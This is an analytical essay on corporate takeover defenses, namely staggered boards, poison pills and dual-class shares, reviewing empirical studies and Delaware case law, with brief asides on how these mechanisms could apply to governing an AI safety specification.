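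In *Takeover defenses work. Is that such a bad thing?*, Mark Gordon replied that nobody should be surprised that defenses work. He argued that without a staggered board, a company's bargaining power would depend on how long it had until its next annual meeting. That is a reasonable case for a minimum wait, but it doesn't show that the wait has to be a year or that a bidder should have to win two elections.

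### Do staggered boards raise or lower a company's value?

Researchers turned to Tobin's *q* to include companies that never receive a bid. They usually calculate it as the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. A higher *q* suggests that investors expect more from the same assets.

Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in an early version of *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, used six surveys from 1990 to 2002, each covering 1,400 to 1,800 American firms. After adjusting for industry, size, age and other governance rules, they found that companies with a staggered board in the charter were worth less, by about 6 percent of market value at the median. Companies with a staggered board only in the bylaws showed no clear difference. Both kinds provide continuity on the board, but only the charter kind protects directors from a determined majority, so Bebchuk and Cohen took the contrast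 as a sign that entrenchment lowered the companies' value.

The contrast is less certain than it looks, because only about a tenth of the staggered boards were established in bylaws. In the basic comparison for 1995 to 2001, *q* was about 5 percent lower at companies whose charters staggered the board and less than 1 percent lower at companies whose bylaws did. The margin of error on the bylaw estimate was about 4 percentage points either way, so the true shortfall could be nearly as large as for charters.

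Low value could also lead companies to adopt staggered boards, if managers of weak companies are keener on protection. Bebchuk and Cohen pointed out that shareholders rarely approved new staggered boards after 1990, so most older companies that had one in the late 1990s had adopted it years earlier. NBER's *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), a summary of a later version of their paper, reports that companies with a staggered board in 1990 had lower values from 1995 to 2002, even after adjusting for their value in 1990. This makes reverse causation less likely, but managers who secured protection in the 1980s may have differed from others in ways that *q* in 1990 did not capture.

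In their 2013 draft, *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe followed the same companies over time, using a sample of 3,023 companies from 1978 to 2011. Companies tended to gain value after adopting a staggered board and lose value after dropping one. This association has the opposite sign from the earlier finding, but the two are compatible. For example, a company's *q* could rise from 1.0 to 1.1 after it staggers its board and still be lower than that of a company that never has a staggered board and stays at 1.5. In their 2014 draft, Cremers and colleagues also found that companies with lower values were more likely to adopt a staggered board.

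The published article, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017), is more cautious. It finds no evidence that staggered boards lower firm value, and finds that they are associated with higher value at innovative companies and at companies that depend more on relationships with employees, suppliers or customers. The proposed explanation resembles Lipton's case for letting boards refuse a bid. For example, a supplier is more willing to build equipment for a single customer if a new owner is unlikely to cancel the arrangement soon.

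Following a company over time controls for permanent differences between companies, such as a strong brand, but it doesn't explain why the company changed its board when it did. Directors may adopt a stagger when they can already see a recovery coming, and a study will then attribute the recovery to the stagger.

Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, reproduced both results with up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, but neither held up in further tests. The negative relation lost statistical significance once they adjusted for other defenses, including poison pills, supermajority rules and large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover. The positive relation depended on treating each company's underlying character as fixed for more than two decades. When they split the period in two and allowed that character to differ between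 the halves, neither half showed a significant effect.

The results of Amihud and colleagues do not settle the debate over staggered boards. Companies with staggered boards tend to have other defenses as well, which makes it hard to separate the effects in a regression. Shorter periods also contain fewer companies that change their boards, so a real effect is harder to detect. Amihud and colleagues conclude that staggered boards help some companies and harm others. That is plausible, but the average effect would also be indistinguishable from zero if staggered boards did very little anywhere. Their results do show that the earlier estimates depend heavily on the choice of statistical model, and this alone is a good reason not to impose or ban staggered boards everywhere.

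A 1990 Massachusetts law comes closer to an experiment, because it imposed staggered boards on all companies incorporated in the state. Self-selection is therefore much less of a concern. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere. After the law, the Massachusetts companies had a higher *q*, invested more in equipment and research, and produced more patents. The gains were concentrated in innovative companies, especially those under close scrutiny from Wall Street. However, the evidence comes from one state in one period, and anything else that helped innovative Massachusetts companies in the 1990s could have contributed to the gains.

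The two Airgas rulings provided another test. The October decision weakened staggered boards at companies that normally held their annual meetings late in the year, because it let shareholders bring the next meeting forward. The November decision reversed this. *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2013) found that share prices moved in ways consistent with investors believing that staggered boards lower value. Cohen and Wang re-examined this result in 2017 and defended it. The design also avoids self-selection, but it measures what investors expected over a few weeks when the length of a delay was in doubt. Investors could be right that a shorter delay makes a profitable sale more likely and still undervalue research that takes ten years to earn a return.

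The studies' results therefore differ partly because they make different comparisons. The Massachusetts and Airgas studies are the most likely to have measured cause and effect, but their results conflict. The Massachusetts study used companies' performance over years, while the Airgas study used traders' immediate reactions. I would give more weight to the Massachusetts result for companies with long research projects, but would not extend it to companies in general.

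### The retreat from staggered boards

In 1998, 59 percent of 2,421 large American companies had a staggered board. Most had adopted it before 1990, when it was a weaker defense. Court decisions around 1990 let directors keep a poison pill in place for as long as they held office, so the only way to defeat the pill was to win board elections. As at Phillips 66, this later change in the rules made the protection stronger than shareholders had knowingly approved.

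Bebchuk and colleagues report that average shareholder support for proposals to return to annual elections rose from 16.4 percent in 1987 to 52.7 percent in 2000. The proposals were advisory, and boards often ignored them. Bausch & Lomb kept its staggered board after one such proposal received 62 percent support. Most staggered boards were established in the company's charter, so removing them required directors to agree to give up their own protection.

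Many of the largest companies eventually dropped their staggered boards. According to the Airgas opinion, 99 Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 had done so over the previous decade, and 89 still had staggered boards in 2010. Harvard Law School's Shareholder Rights Project then pressed S&P 500 companies to follow, relying on the studies that linked staggered boards to lower value. Both sides had a stake in the debate. Bebchuk, the leading critic of staggered boards, directed the project. Lipton, who invented the poison pill and whose law firm advises boards, declared in 2017 that Cremers and Sepe had won the argument. Amihud and colleagues' findings undercut both positions, but many companies had already dropped their staggered boards by then.

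Staff at the US securities regulator no longer review the merits of most requests to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot, so a board that omits one takes a greater risk of being sued. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counts 622 shareholder proposals at Russell 3000 companies in the first half of 2026. The total has fallen since 2024, while the share concerned with governance has grown. Some staggered boards survive even when directors formally ask shareholders to end them, as a failed vote at Eli Lilly showed in May 2026.

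Among companies going public, by contrast, the proportion with a staggered board rose from 34 percent in 1991–92 to 82 percent in a small sample from 1999. Investors who buy when a company goes public can at least factor the staggered board into the price they pay. The AI developer Anthropic also plans to have a staggered board.

### What the delay buys

A delay of a year or more gives shareholders time to examine a challenger's plans and directors time to look for a better offer. In September 2010, during Air Products' bid for Airgas, three of its nominees were elected to the Airgas board to help the takeover succeed. By late October, after a few weeks inside the company, they had joined the other directors in rejecting the offer as "grossly inadequate". Had Air Products won the whole board in September, its nominees might have approved the sale before learning enough to object to the price.

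The same delay protects directors who should be removed. Suppose six of the nine people who control an AI safety specification have begun to loosen it for commercial reasons, and every voter wants them out. The first election might remove three of the six, or none if the seats up for election belong to their opponents. In that case, all six would have another year to keep amending the specification. Staggered terms do nothing to slow the changes that sitting directors make. A power to remove directors for cause would help against fraud, but probably not against bad judgement.

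Bebchuk and colleagues proposed a compromise. If a board lost one election fought over a bid, the remaining directors would keep their seats but could no longer use a poison pill to block the bid. The company would keep some continuity, and shareholders would get a decisive vote within about a year. At Airgas, the board would have lost that power in September, before Air Products' own nominees had turned against the price. Shareholders could still have refused to sell, but they would have had to decide without knowing that the nominees would come to oppose the price.

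## Poison pills: an automatic penalty for gathering control

A poison pill stops a bidder from buying a majority of the shares while waiting out a staggered board. The company gives every shareholder rights to buy new shares at a discount, which take effect only if someone's stake passes a set level, usually between 10 and 20 percent. Whoever crosses that level loses these rights, so their stake is diluted when the other shareholders buy the discounted shares. The board can adopt a pill without asking shareholders, and it can cancel one to let a buyer it approves of go ahead.

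### What happens when a buyer crosses the line

In June 1997 Toll Brothers, an American builder of luxury homes, adopted a pill that was standard in most respects. *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc*, a 1998 Delaware ruling published on FindLaw, describes how it worked. The company attached one right to each share. If anyone acquired 15 percent of the company, every right except the buyer's would let its holder pay $100 for stock worth $200. If the buyer then merged with Toll Brothers, those holders could also buy the buyer's shares at half price. The directors could cancel, or "redeem", the rights at any time before they expired in 2007.

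To see the size of the penalty, suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 and a buyer acquires 15 million of them, worth $750 million. Each of the other 85 million shares carries a right to buy $200 of stock, which is four shares at the old price, for $100. If every holder uses the right, the company issues 340 million new shares and collects $8.5 billion. It was worth $5 billion before, so each share is now worth

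($5 billion + $8.5 billion) ÷ 440 million ≈ $30.68

The buyer still has 15 million shares, but they are now 3.4 percent of the company instead of 15 percent and are worth about $460 million. The other shareholders have gained the $290 million the buyer lost. A holder who started with one $50 share and $100 in cash now has five shares worth about $153 in total. A holder who ignored the right would have one share worth about $31, so almost everyone has a reason to use it.

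Control also becomes more expensive. The buyer originally needed another 35 million shares to reach half of the company, which would have cost $1.75 billion at $50 each. It now needs another 205 million, which would cost about $6.3 billion at the new price.

Many pills also let the board skip the payment and swap each valid right for one share. In the example, the company would then issue 85 million shares. The buyer would still own 8.1 percent, but that stake would be worth only about $405 million because the other shareholders would have put no new money into the company. Open Casebook's *Moran v. Household International* describes a pill as generally cutting the buyer's stake by about half, which is close to this version.

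Open Casebook counts only one bidder that crossed a poison pill's trigger in the three decades after courts approved them. The target, Selectica, had set its trigger at 5 percent to preserve a tax advantage. It had to issue so much new stock that trading in its shares stopped for a time, and it broke the exchange's listing rules. To buy control without triggering the pill, a bidder has to persuade the board to redeem the rights, so it has to negotiate with the directors even if its offer is to the shareholders.

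### How the courts came to accept the pill

Delaware law has long required a board's approval for a merger, but it gave the board no formal role in a tender offer, even though both can transfer control. In *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, a ruling discussed below, Chandler (2011) explains that lawyers designed the pill to fill this gap. The pill let directors block a sale that shareholders might want, so the courts had to decide when directors could be trusted with that power.

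The Delaware Supreme Court set the test in *Unocal v. Mesa* (1985), a case about a different defense. According to Justia's text of the opinion, Mesa owned about 13 percent of Unocal, an oil company, and offered to buy another 37 percent. Mesa offered cash for those shares and planned to give the remaining shareholders securities later, so shareholders who feared being left with the securities had a reason to sell quickly. Unocal offered to buy back shares from everyone except Mesa. The court allowed this offer because it was "reasonable in relation to the threat posed".

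Directors who resist a bid may be protecting their own jobs, so under the Unocal test they must justify a defense before a court will defer to them. They must show that they investigated in good faith, had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and responded proportionately. A defense fails if it coerces shareholders or leaves a challenger no realistic way to win control. Any other defense must fall within a range of reasonable responses.

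Household International adopted its pill before any bid arrived. The US securities regulator supported the shareholders who challenged it, according to vLex's *Moran v. Household International*, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill in November 1985. Law firm Wachtell Lipton's *Share Purchase Rights Plans* (1985) quotes the court's reasoning that planning ahead might reduce the risk of poor judgement under the pressure of a bid. The argument has some merit, because a penalty set in advance is harder to aim at a particular opponent. But with no bid to examine, a court has less evidence for judging whether the penalty is proportionate.

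The Moran court held that directors would have to justify any later refusal to redeem the pill under the same test. It also reasoned that a bidder could stay just below Household's 20 percent trigger and ask shareholders to replace the board. Household had no staggered board, so shareholders could replace all its directors at a single annual election.

### Who may cancel the rights

Bidders took up the court's suggestion and combined a tender offer with a proxy fight, so that newly elected directors could redeem the pill and let the purchase go ahead. Some boards then tried to stop their successors from redeeming the pill. Toll Brothers adopted what lawyers call a "dead hand" pill, which could be redeemed only by directors who had been in office when the board adopted it, or by successors they had approved.

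A Toll Brothers shareholder sued, and in July 1998 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case. Under Delaware law, some directors can have more power than others only if the charter provides for it and shareholders elect them to those positions. Toll Brothers' charter allegedly had no such provision. The clause could also force shareholders who wanted a bid to succeed to re-elect the directors who opposed it, because only those directors could accept it. The company argued that the harm was remote because a bidder would have to keep its offer open for more than a year and win two elections before the clause made any difference. The court answered that few bidders would try, so the clause could deter offers from the day the board adopted it. The court found the shareholder's claim legally valid but did not make a final judgment on the pill.

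Quickturn, which made equipment for testing chip designs, tried a milder clause. In August 1998 a rival, Mentor Graphics, offered $12.125 a share for the company, whose stock had closed at $8 the day before. FindLaw's *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* reports that Quickturn's board replaced its dead-hand clause with a six-month delay. During those six months, a newly elected board could not redeem the pill if doing so would help a bidder who had backed its election. The clause applied equally to every director, and the board sensibly argued that new directors needed time to learn what the company was worth. Air Products' nominees at Airgas later changed their minds, which suggests that such a period can matter.

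The Delaware Supreme Court struck the clause down anyway. Quickturn's charter did not limit the board's authority, and the old directors could not use a pill to take away their successors' power to negotiate a sale. Because the reasoning concerns who may impose a limit as well as how long it lasts, a charter provision, which shareholders would have to approve, might survive even though a clause adopted by directors alone did not.

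FindLaw's survey of dead-hand clauses describes cases in which New York and Delaware courts struck the clauses down, while federal judges applying Georgia and Pennsylvania law let them stand. Delaware's position may be less settled than it was, because in 2024 its legislature gave companies more freedom to restrict their boards through contracts with shareholders.

### How long a board can hold out

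In November 2010, the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on directors' terms left Air Products at least eight months from another election at Airgas. In December, Air Products raised its cash offer for all Airgas shares to $70 a share and called this its "best and final" price. Airgas's directors thought the company would fetch at least $78 a share in a sale, and three investment banks advised them that $70 was too low. Air Products asked the Court of Chancery to order the board to redeem its pill so that shareholders could decide.

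On February 15, 2011, Chandler, the judge, ruled for Airgas but made clear that he disagreed with the law he was applying. He thought the pill had already served its purpose, because Airgas had used the time to publish four quarters of improving results and its directors had explained their objections widely and repeatedly. He struggled to see how an all-cash offer to well-informed shareholders could threaten anyone. But the Delaware Supreme Court had recognised an inadequate price as a threat, and he was bound by that precedent.

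The higher court relied on "substantive coercion", the risk that shareholders will accept a low offer because they wrongly disbelieve what managers tell them about the company's value. Two law professors, Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman, had coined the term in the 1980s. They intended a standard that would require managers to show in detail how their own plan would leave shareholders better off. In Interco (1988), the Court of Chancery similarly held that a board could use a pill to gain time to find a better deal, but that shareholders should usually be free to choose once that time had run out. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that approach in 1990 because it required judges to compare rival business plans. Gilson later complained that the court had adopted his term without the standard he meant by it.

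The court's worry about judges is reasonable, since they have no special skill in valuing industrial gas companies, but they can order a board to let shareholders decide without valuing anything. Airgas had a stronger argument in the makeup of its shareholders. By then many were arbitrageurs, investors who buy after a bid in the hope of a quick profit when it succeeds, and a majority of shareholders would probably have sold at $70. John Clancey, whom Air Products itself had nominated, told the other directors, "We have to protect the pill." He feared, as Lipton had, that a majority might sell and strand the other holders. A separate vote on the bid would have eased that fear, but the arbitrageurs could still have voted.

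Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* explains that after the ruling, Air Products could seek a 67 percent vote to remove the whole board or wait for the next annual meeting. Air Products withdrew its bid instead. Ribstein (2011), in *The Airgas decision*, welcomed the ruling for keeping Delaware law stable and argued that unhappy shareholders should replace the board or get the statute changed. He also noted that Airgas shares fell from $63.73 to $61. Shareholders who sold then missed the $70 offer. Those who held until Air Liquide bought Airgas in 2016 received $143 a share, a return of more than 14 percent a year on the $70 they had been unable to take. The directors' valuation looks sound in hindsight, but one good outcome doesn't show how often boards use this power well.

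### Deciding who counts as one buyer

Several investors can easily avoid a trigger based on one investor's stake by each staying below it and acting together, so a pill has to define when separate holders count as a single buyer. Williams, an American pipeline company, went further than others in March 2020, after the pandemic and an oil price war had cut its share price by more than half. One director, a retired takeover lawyer who described the pill as "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance", proposed a one-year plan with a 5 percent trigger. No bidder had appeared, but he wanted a year free of shareholder activism, meaning investors' efforts to change how a company is run. The board adopted the pill after discussing it on two consecutive evenings. Most directors later admitted that they hadn't read its main terms.

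The plan combined the stakes of investors who were "acting in concert", a term it defined very broadly. Two investors could count as doing so without any agreement if they knowingly worked in parallel to influence control and the board found one further sign of cooperation, such as exchanging information or attending meetings. A "daisy chain" clause also grouped investors who had each cooperated with the same third party, even if they had never heard of each other. Directors and officers were exempt when acting in those roles, so they could coordinate without triggering the penalty.

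In *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, McCormick (2021) struck the pill down after a trial. She illustrated the problem with two imaginary shareholders, Remus and Lupin, who each own 3 percent. Remus asks the company for environmental and social reforms and threatens a proxy fight. If Lupin agrees with him and discusses the proposal with the board or other shareholders, the board could treat the pair as a single holder of 6 percent and trigger the pill. The directors called this far-fetched. McCormick replied that investors have to plan around what a board could do, so the clause would discourage conversations even if the board never used it.

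Under the Unocal test, McCormick held that directors may not treat activism in general as a threat, because that amounts to claiming they know better than shareholders how shareholders should vote. She was more open to the concern that someone might secretly build a large stake, since federal rules then gave investors ten days to report passing 5 percent, and they could keep buying in the meantime. But a milder pill could have dealt with that, such as one that exempted investors who disclosed their holdings within two days. Williams was so large that even a 5 percent stake cost about $650 million, more than an investor could spend on most companies before triggering a pill with a higher threshold. McCormick's main objection was to the "acting in concert" clause.

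Any rule against gathering control has to define what counts as acting together, which Williams handled badly. Allies can avoid a rule that counts only formal agreements by not making one, but a rule that counts parallel conduct may punish people for discovering that they agree, and the incumbents may be the ones who decide what counts. McCormick required the directors to prove that their definition was reasonable. *The New Unocal* (2023) describes how the Delaware Supreme Court has since extended this test to board actions that interfere with shareholders' votes, which courts had previously reviewed under a separate and stricter standard.

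### Do pills stop takeovers?

The first large studies suggested that pills do more to help targets bargain than to prevent sales. Robert Comment and William Schwert, in *Poison or Placebo?* (1995), found that pills had not systematically deterred takeovers of American companies, and that shareholders of companies with pills received higher premiums when a takeover happened. This fits with Air Products raising its public offer for Airgas by $10 a share, and with the Toll Brothers court's observation that pills had often led to bidding contests and better prices.

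John Coates described a serious flaw in this comparison in *Takeover Defenses in the Shadow of the Pill* (2000). A board can adopt a pill overnight after a bid arrives, and bidders know this, so a company without a pill still has what Coates called a "shadow pill". Comparing such companies with those that already have a pill shows little about what pills do, because the two groups differ mainly in when their boards did the paperwork. For example, a researcher would have recorded Williams as undefended at the start of 2020 because it had no pill in force, but its lawyers kept a draft ready, which the board had last reviewed in October 2019.

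Emiliano Catan's *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (2019) tested the point by following companies as they adopted and dropped pills. Companies tended to lose value before they adopted a pill, which helps explain why earlier studies had linked pills with low value. Dropping a pill had no detectable effect on value, as one would expect if a company keeps its shadow pill after dropping the real one. The study can't show whether the power to adopt a pill has any effect, because every company in the study kept that power. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare companies whose boards may use a pill with companies whose boards may not, and nearly all large American companies are in the first group.

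Shadow pills also help explain how boards could give up so many pills without becoming easy targets. According to figures that Williams's bankers gave its board, the number of active pills at American public companies fell from 946 at the end of 2009 to 55 at the end of 2019. When share prices collapsed in 2020, 21 companies adopted pills between March 13 and April 6, and 13 of them were facing activist campaigns. Only the Williams pill had a 5 percent trigger. Boards can therefore bring the defense back quickly, but these figures don't show whether it helped, because companies adopted the pills near the bottom of a crash and many of their share prices would probably have recovered anyway.

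### The power to waive the penalty

A pill can also restrain an insider. In 2004 the board of Hollinger International, a newspaper company, adopted one against Conrad Black, who already controlled the company and was trying to transfer control to the Barclay brothers. Black had changed the bylaws to hamper the directors. Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution* reports that the Court of Chancery struck down his bylaws because he had made them in bad faith, and upheld the pill. The pill worked against an incumbent because the directors who controlled it opposed him and a court was willing to protect their authority. If Black had regained control of the board, his allies could have redeemed the pill.

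Directors who can waive a poison pill's penalty choose which buyers face it. Shareholders have no say in that choice until the next election, and courts differ on how far directors may go in the meantime. An AI developer could copy the mechanism by cutting the voting power of anyone who gathers too many votes on its safety specification. But if the developer could waive the penalty, it could let an ally take control of the amendment process while using the rule to keep critics out.

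## Dual-class shares and the clauses that end them

Poison pills and staggered boards delay a challenger, but shareholders can still eventually replace the directors. Dual-class shares can take that power away. A company issues two kinds of common stock with equal claims on its profits but different numbers of votes. The public buys the low-vote shares, while founders or other insiders keep the high-vote ones. *Incentives vs. Control* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2004) found that ten votes to one was the most common ratio, and called the structure perhaps the most powerful takeover defense possible. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk kept more than 80 percent of the votes with about 42 percent of the equity, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026).

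### The arithmetic of unequal votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. Her share of the votes is

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

which passes one half once *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, she controls the company with just over 1/11 of the equity, about 9.1 percent. If the company is worth $11 billion, that is a little over $1 billion of stock instead of $5.5 billion.

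| Share of votes wanted | Equity needed at one vote per share | At ten votes | At twenty votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Two-thirds | 66.7% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 80 percent | 80% | 28.6% | 16.7% |

Supermajority rules therefore restrain such a founder much less than they appear to. If she holds a sixth of the equity in ten-vote shares, she can meet a two-thirds requirement alone, and the other shareholders can block her only where they vote as a separate class.

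A founder can also gain control without buying more shares, because high-vote shares typically turn into low-vote shares when their holder sells them. Suppose she owns 10 percent of a company and venture capital funds own 20 percent, all in ten-vote shares, while the public owns the other 70 percent in one-vote shares. When the funds sell their shares to the public, her voting power rises from 27 percent to 52.6 percent.

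### Why the gap weakens incentives

Owning part of a company gives a controller a reason to protect its value. With one vote per share, anyone who holds a majority of the votes also bears more than half of any loss. Dual-class shares can give a majority of the votes to someone who bears less than half of the loss.

A founder might consider an acquisition that would cost the company $100 million but be worth $15 million to her in prestige and influence. If she owned half the equity, the deal would cost her $50 million and she would reject it. With 9.1 percent, it costs her $9.1 million, so she comes out $5.9 million ahead. In general, a controller who owns a fraction α of the equity gains from any decision whose private benefit to her exceeds α times the damage to the company, and she is hard to remove afterwards.

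Equity is an even weaker safeguard for an AI safety rule, because most of the harm from loosening the rule could fall on people outside the company. Even a founder who owned all the stock would not bear that harm.

### What happens to companies as the gap widens

Dual-class companies let researchers measure the effect of insiders' ownership separately from the effect of their votes, which is hard to do in ordinary companies. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) used a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, where insiders held on average about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the equity. Tobin's *q* rose with insiders' ownership and fell with their votes.

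Companies choose their share structure, so the pattern does not prove that votes reduce value. Gompers and colleagues tried to isolate the causal effect by predicting dual-class status from traits that companies had when they listed, such as being named after a person. The link between votes and value then almost disappeared, while the link between ownership and value mostly held. Adams and Ferreira object that a personal name is a sign of a founding family, whose presence may affect value directly. The finding that holds up best is that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of them.

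Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for the decisions through which value might be lost. They divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity, using data on up to 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher:

- an extra dollar of company cash was worth about 8 cents less to outside shareholders, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it;
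- the chief executive's pay was $1.05 million a year higher, against an average of $3.54 million;
- the company's share price did about 1 percentage point worse in the five days around the announcement of an acquisition.

Insiders with a high ratio also seemed less willing to abandon a bad deal. Among the quarter of acquisitions that investors received worst, the estimated chance of withdrawal was 9.3 percent where the ratio was low and 0.6 percent where it was high. These estimates rest on few cases, since companies withdrew only 24 of the 434 deals. Because the ratio rises when insiders own less of the company, even if their votes stay the same, Adams and Ferreira think low ownership may explain the results as well as excess votes do.

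Evidence on dismissals gives less support to the entrenchment argument. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies, each matched with two single-class ones. In a given year, the chance that the chief executive resigned or the board replaced them was 7.0 percent in one group and 7.6 percent in the other. However, buyers acquired 16 percent of the dual-class companies and 32 percent of the single-class ones. The sample is small, and a change of chief executive may not change who controls the company, because a founder who steps down can keep the votes.

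### An advantage that fades

The strongest argument for unequal votes is that a young company's founders may understand the business better than the investors who could otherwise dismiss them. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compared 563 companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019 to single-class companies of similar size, industry, profitability and listing date. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20 and the others 2.81, a premium of about 14 percent. The premium shrank over the next six years and became a discount from about the seventh. In two of three robustness tests, the discount appeared only after nine years.

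Only companies led by founders aged 49 or younger had a clear early premium. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened. The average gap grew from 14.7 percentage points in the first year to 22.7 in the eighth.

Cremers and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that strong investor demand for the most sought-after companies may both raise their share prices and allow their founders to insist on dual-class shares. The prices would then fall as enthusiasm waned. This explanation accounts less well for the steeper fall in companies where the gap widened.

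Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar decline in data from 1971 to 2015. As dual-class companies aged, their profit margins, innovation and labour productivity also declined relative to single-class companies. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), which replaces that paper, has a better design because it follows companies that changed structure. It covers 186 switches to dual-class shares and 224 back to a single class. In the year a company adopted dual-class shares, its *q* rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept a single class. The gain lasted about five years and had essentially disappeared after ten.

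In contrast to the 2019 paper's findings, other patents cited companies' later patents more often after a switch to dual-class shares, and the increase lasted. Older dual-class companies may therefore be less innovative than their peers but more innovative than they would have been with a single class of shares. Before the switch, the companies that switched had followed the same trends as the others, which makes it less likely that earlier success caused the change. As with staggered boards, though, founders may have switched because they could see a good project coming.

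### Rising listings and healthy returns

Investors have increasingly accepted unequal votes, even if these become costly with age. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts dual-class shares in 1.4 percent of new American listings in 1980, 6.6 percent in 2000 and 41.1 percent (37 of 90) in 2025. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 had them that year. Adams and Ferreira get about 35 percent for 2025 from a sample that leaves out some tax-driven structures.

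Ritter also calculated how investors fared over the three years after a listing, for companies that listed between 1980 and 2024.

| Companies | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
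| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

These figures are good news for people who bought the shares, but they are weak evidence of how well founders govern. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share if its founder took nothing for herself, and investors expect her to take $20. They pay $80. If she takes exactly what they expected, they earn a normal return on their $80, even though she has taken $20 a share. Returns suffer only when a controller turns out worse than investors expected. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of listings from 1990 to 1998 that fits this account. Dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings, and their later returns were normal.

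High returns can also reflect risk. Anderson and colleagues, also discussed by Adams and Ferreira, found that low-vote shareholders in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family. They interpret the difference as compensation for the risk that the family will exploit outsiders, although talented families would produce the same pattern. A 2020 review of American studies on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that dual-class companies had lower valuations on average, better operating performance and returns at least as high, which could mean that investors discount the shares too heavily. In any case, Ritter's three-year window ends well before companies reach the age at which Cremers and colleagues found a discount.

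### The case against perpetual control

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that dual-class shares should not last forever. They reasoned, according to Cremers and colleagues, that a founder's special vision matters less once she has carried it out, and that her incentives worsen as she sells stock. But she is unlikely to give up her extra votes voluntarily. If she owns 10 percent of the company and moving to a single class of shares would raise its value by $1 billion, she would gain $100 million, and she will refuse if control is worth more to her than that. The less she owns, the less she gains from agreeing, so the structure becomes harder to remove just as it becomes more harmful. Only about 18 percent of the dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues studied moved to a single class within nine years of listing.

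Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a sunset clause under which shareholders unconnected to the controller would vote, after a fixed number of years, on whether to keep the dual-class structure. Without their approval, all shares would carry one vote each.

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon opposed age-based sunsets in a 2019 article on the problems of sunsets. Any fixed date relies on averages, and companies vary widely. A company may still need its founder in the eighth year, while a bad founder can do serious damage in the second. A controller about to lose her votes may also hurry to sell the company or extract what she can. The renewal vote that Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed would let a company keep a founder it still needs, if voters can judge the founder, but it would not prevent early damage or remove the temptation to sell or extract near the end. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's later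 chapter, *Dual Class Stock* (2023), treats unequal votes as one of several ways to customise shareholders' control. According to Adams and Ferreira, the hard questions on that view include who counts as a controller and what duties controllers owe.

Kim and colleagues make a more surprising objection: the prospect of private benefits may be what motivates founders to build the company. In their model, a founder decides at the start how much effort to invest, and later diverts a growing fraction of the company's cash flow,

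*b*(*t*) = φ(1 − *e*^(−τ*t*))

where φ is the most she can ever take and τ is how quickly she becomes entrenched. If φ is 20 percent and τ is 0.1, she takes about 2 percent after one year and 13 percent after ten. With one vote per share, shareholders would dismiss her as soon as her work was done. She foresees this and works less hard. A sunset brings the possible dismissal closer and has a weaker version of the same effect.

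As evidence, they report that companies without a sunset lost value when they moved to a single class, while companies with a sunset did not. They infer that sunsets had already weakened the founders' incentives. But investors may have expected the change because of the sunset clause, and so had little to react to when it happened. The model also leaves out other ways of rewarding founders, such as pay. Even if the model is right about inventors, future opportunities for self-dealing would be an unsuitable reward for looking after a safety rule.

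Another reply is that unequal votes can make control easier to sell. A buyer needs fewer shares, so a founder with inside knowledge of their value is less able to hold out for a better price. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of 142 companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for comparable companies. The recent venture-backed companies were acquired less often, which suggests that this does not hold everywhere.

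Founders often argue that their work is too important to leave to shareholders. Musk said in 2025 that he did not feel comfortable building "a robot army" at Tesla, which has one class of shares, if investors could oust him on the recommendation of voting advisers. The argument has some merit when outsiders are careless, but a reckless founder could also use it to keep control.

### Who can stop the clock

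Sunsets differ in what triggers them, and so in how easily a controller can avoid them.

| Type | High votes end when | How a controller can avoid it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | A set number of years has passed | Only by changing the clause or winning an extension | Whoever votes on the extension |
| Event | The founder dies, leaves or transfers her shares | By staying in her post or keeping the shares | Often the controller, by not triggering it |
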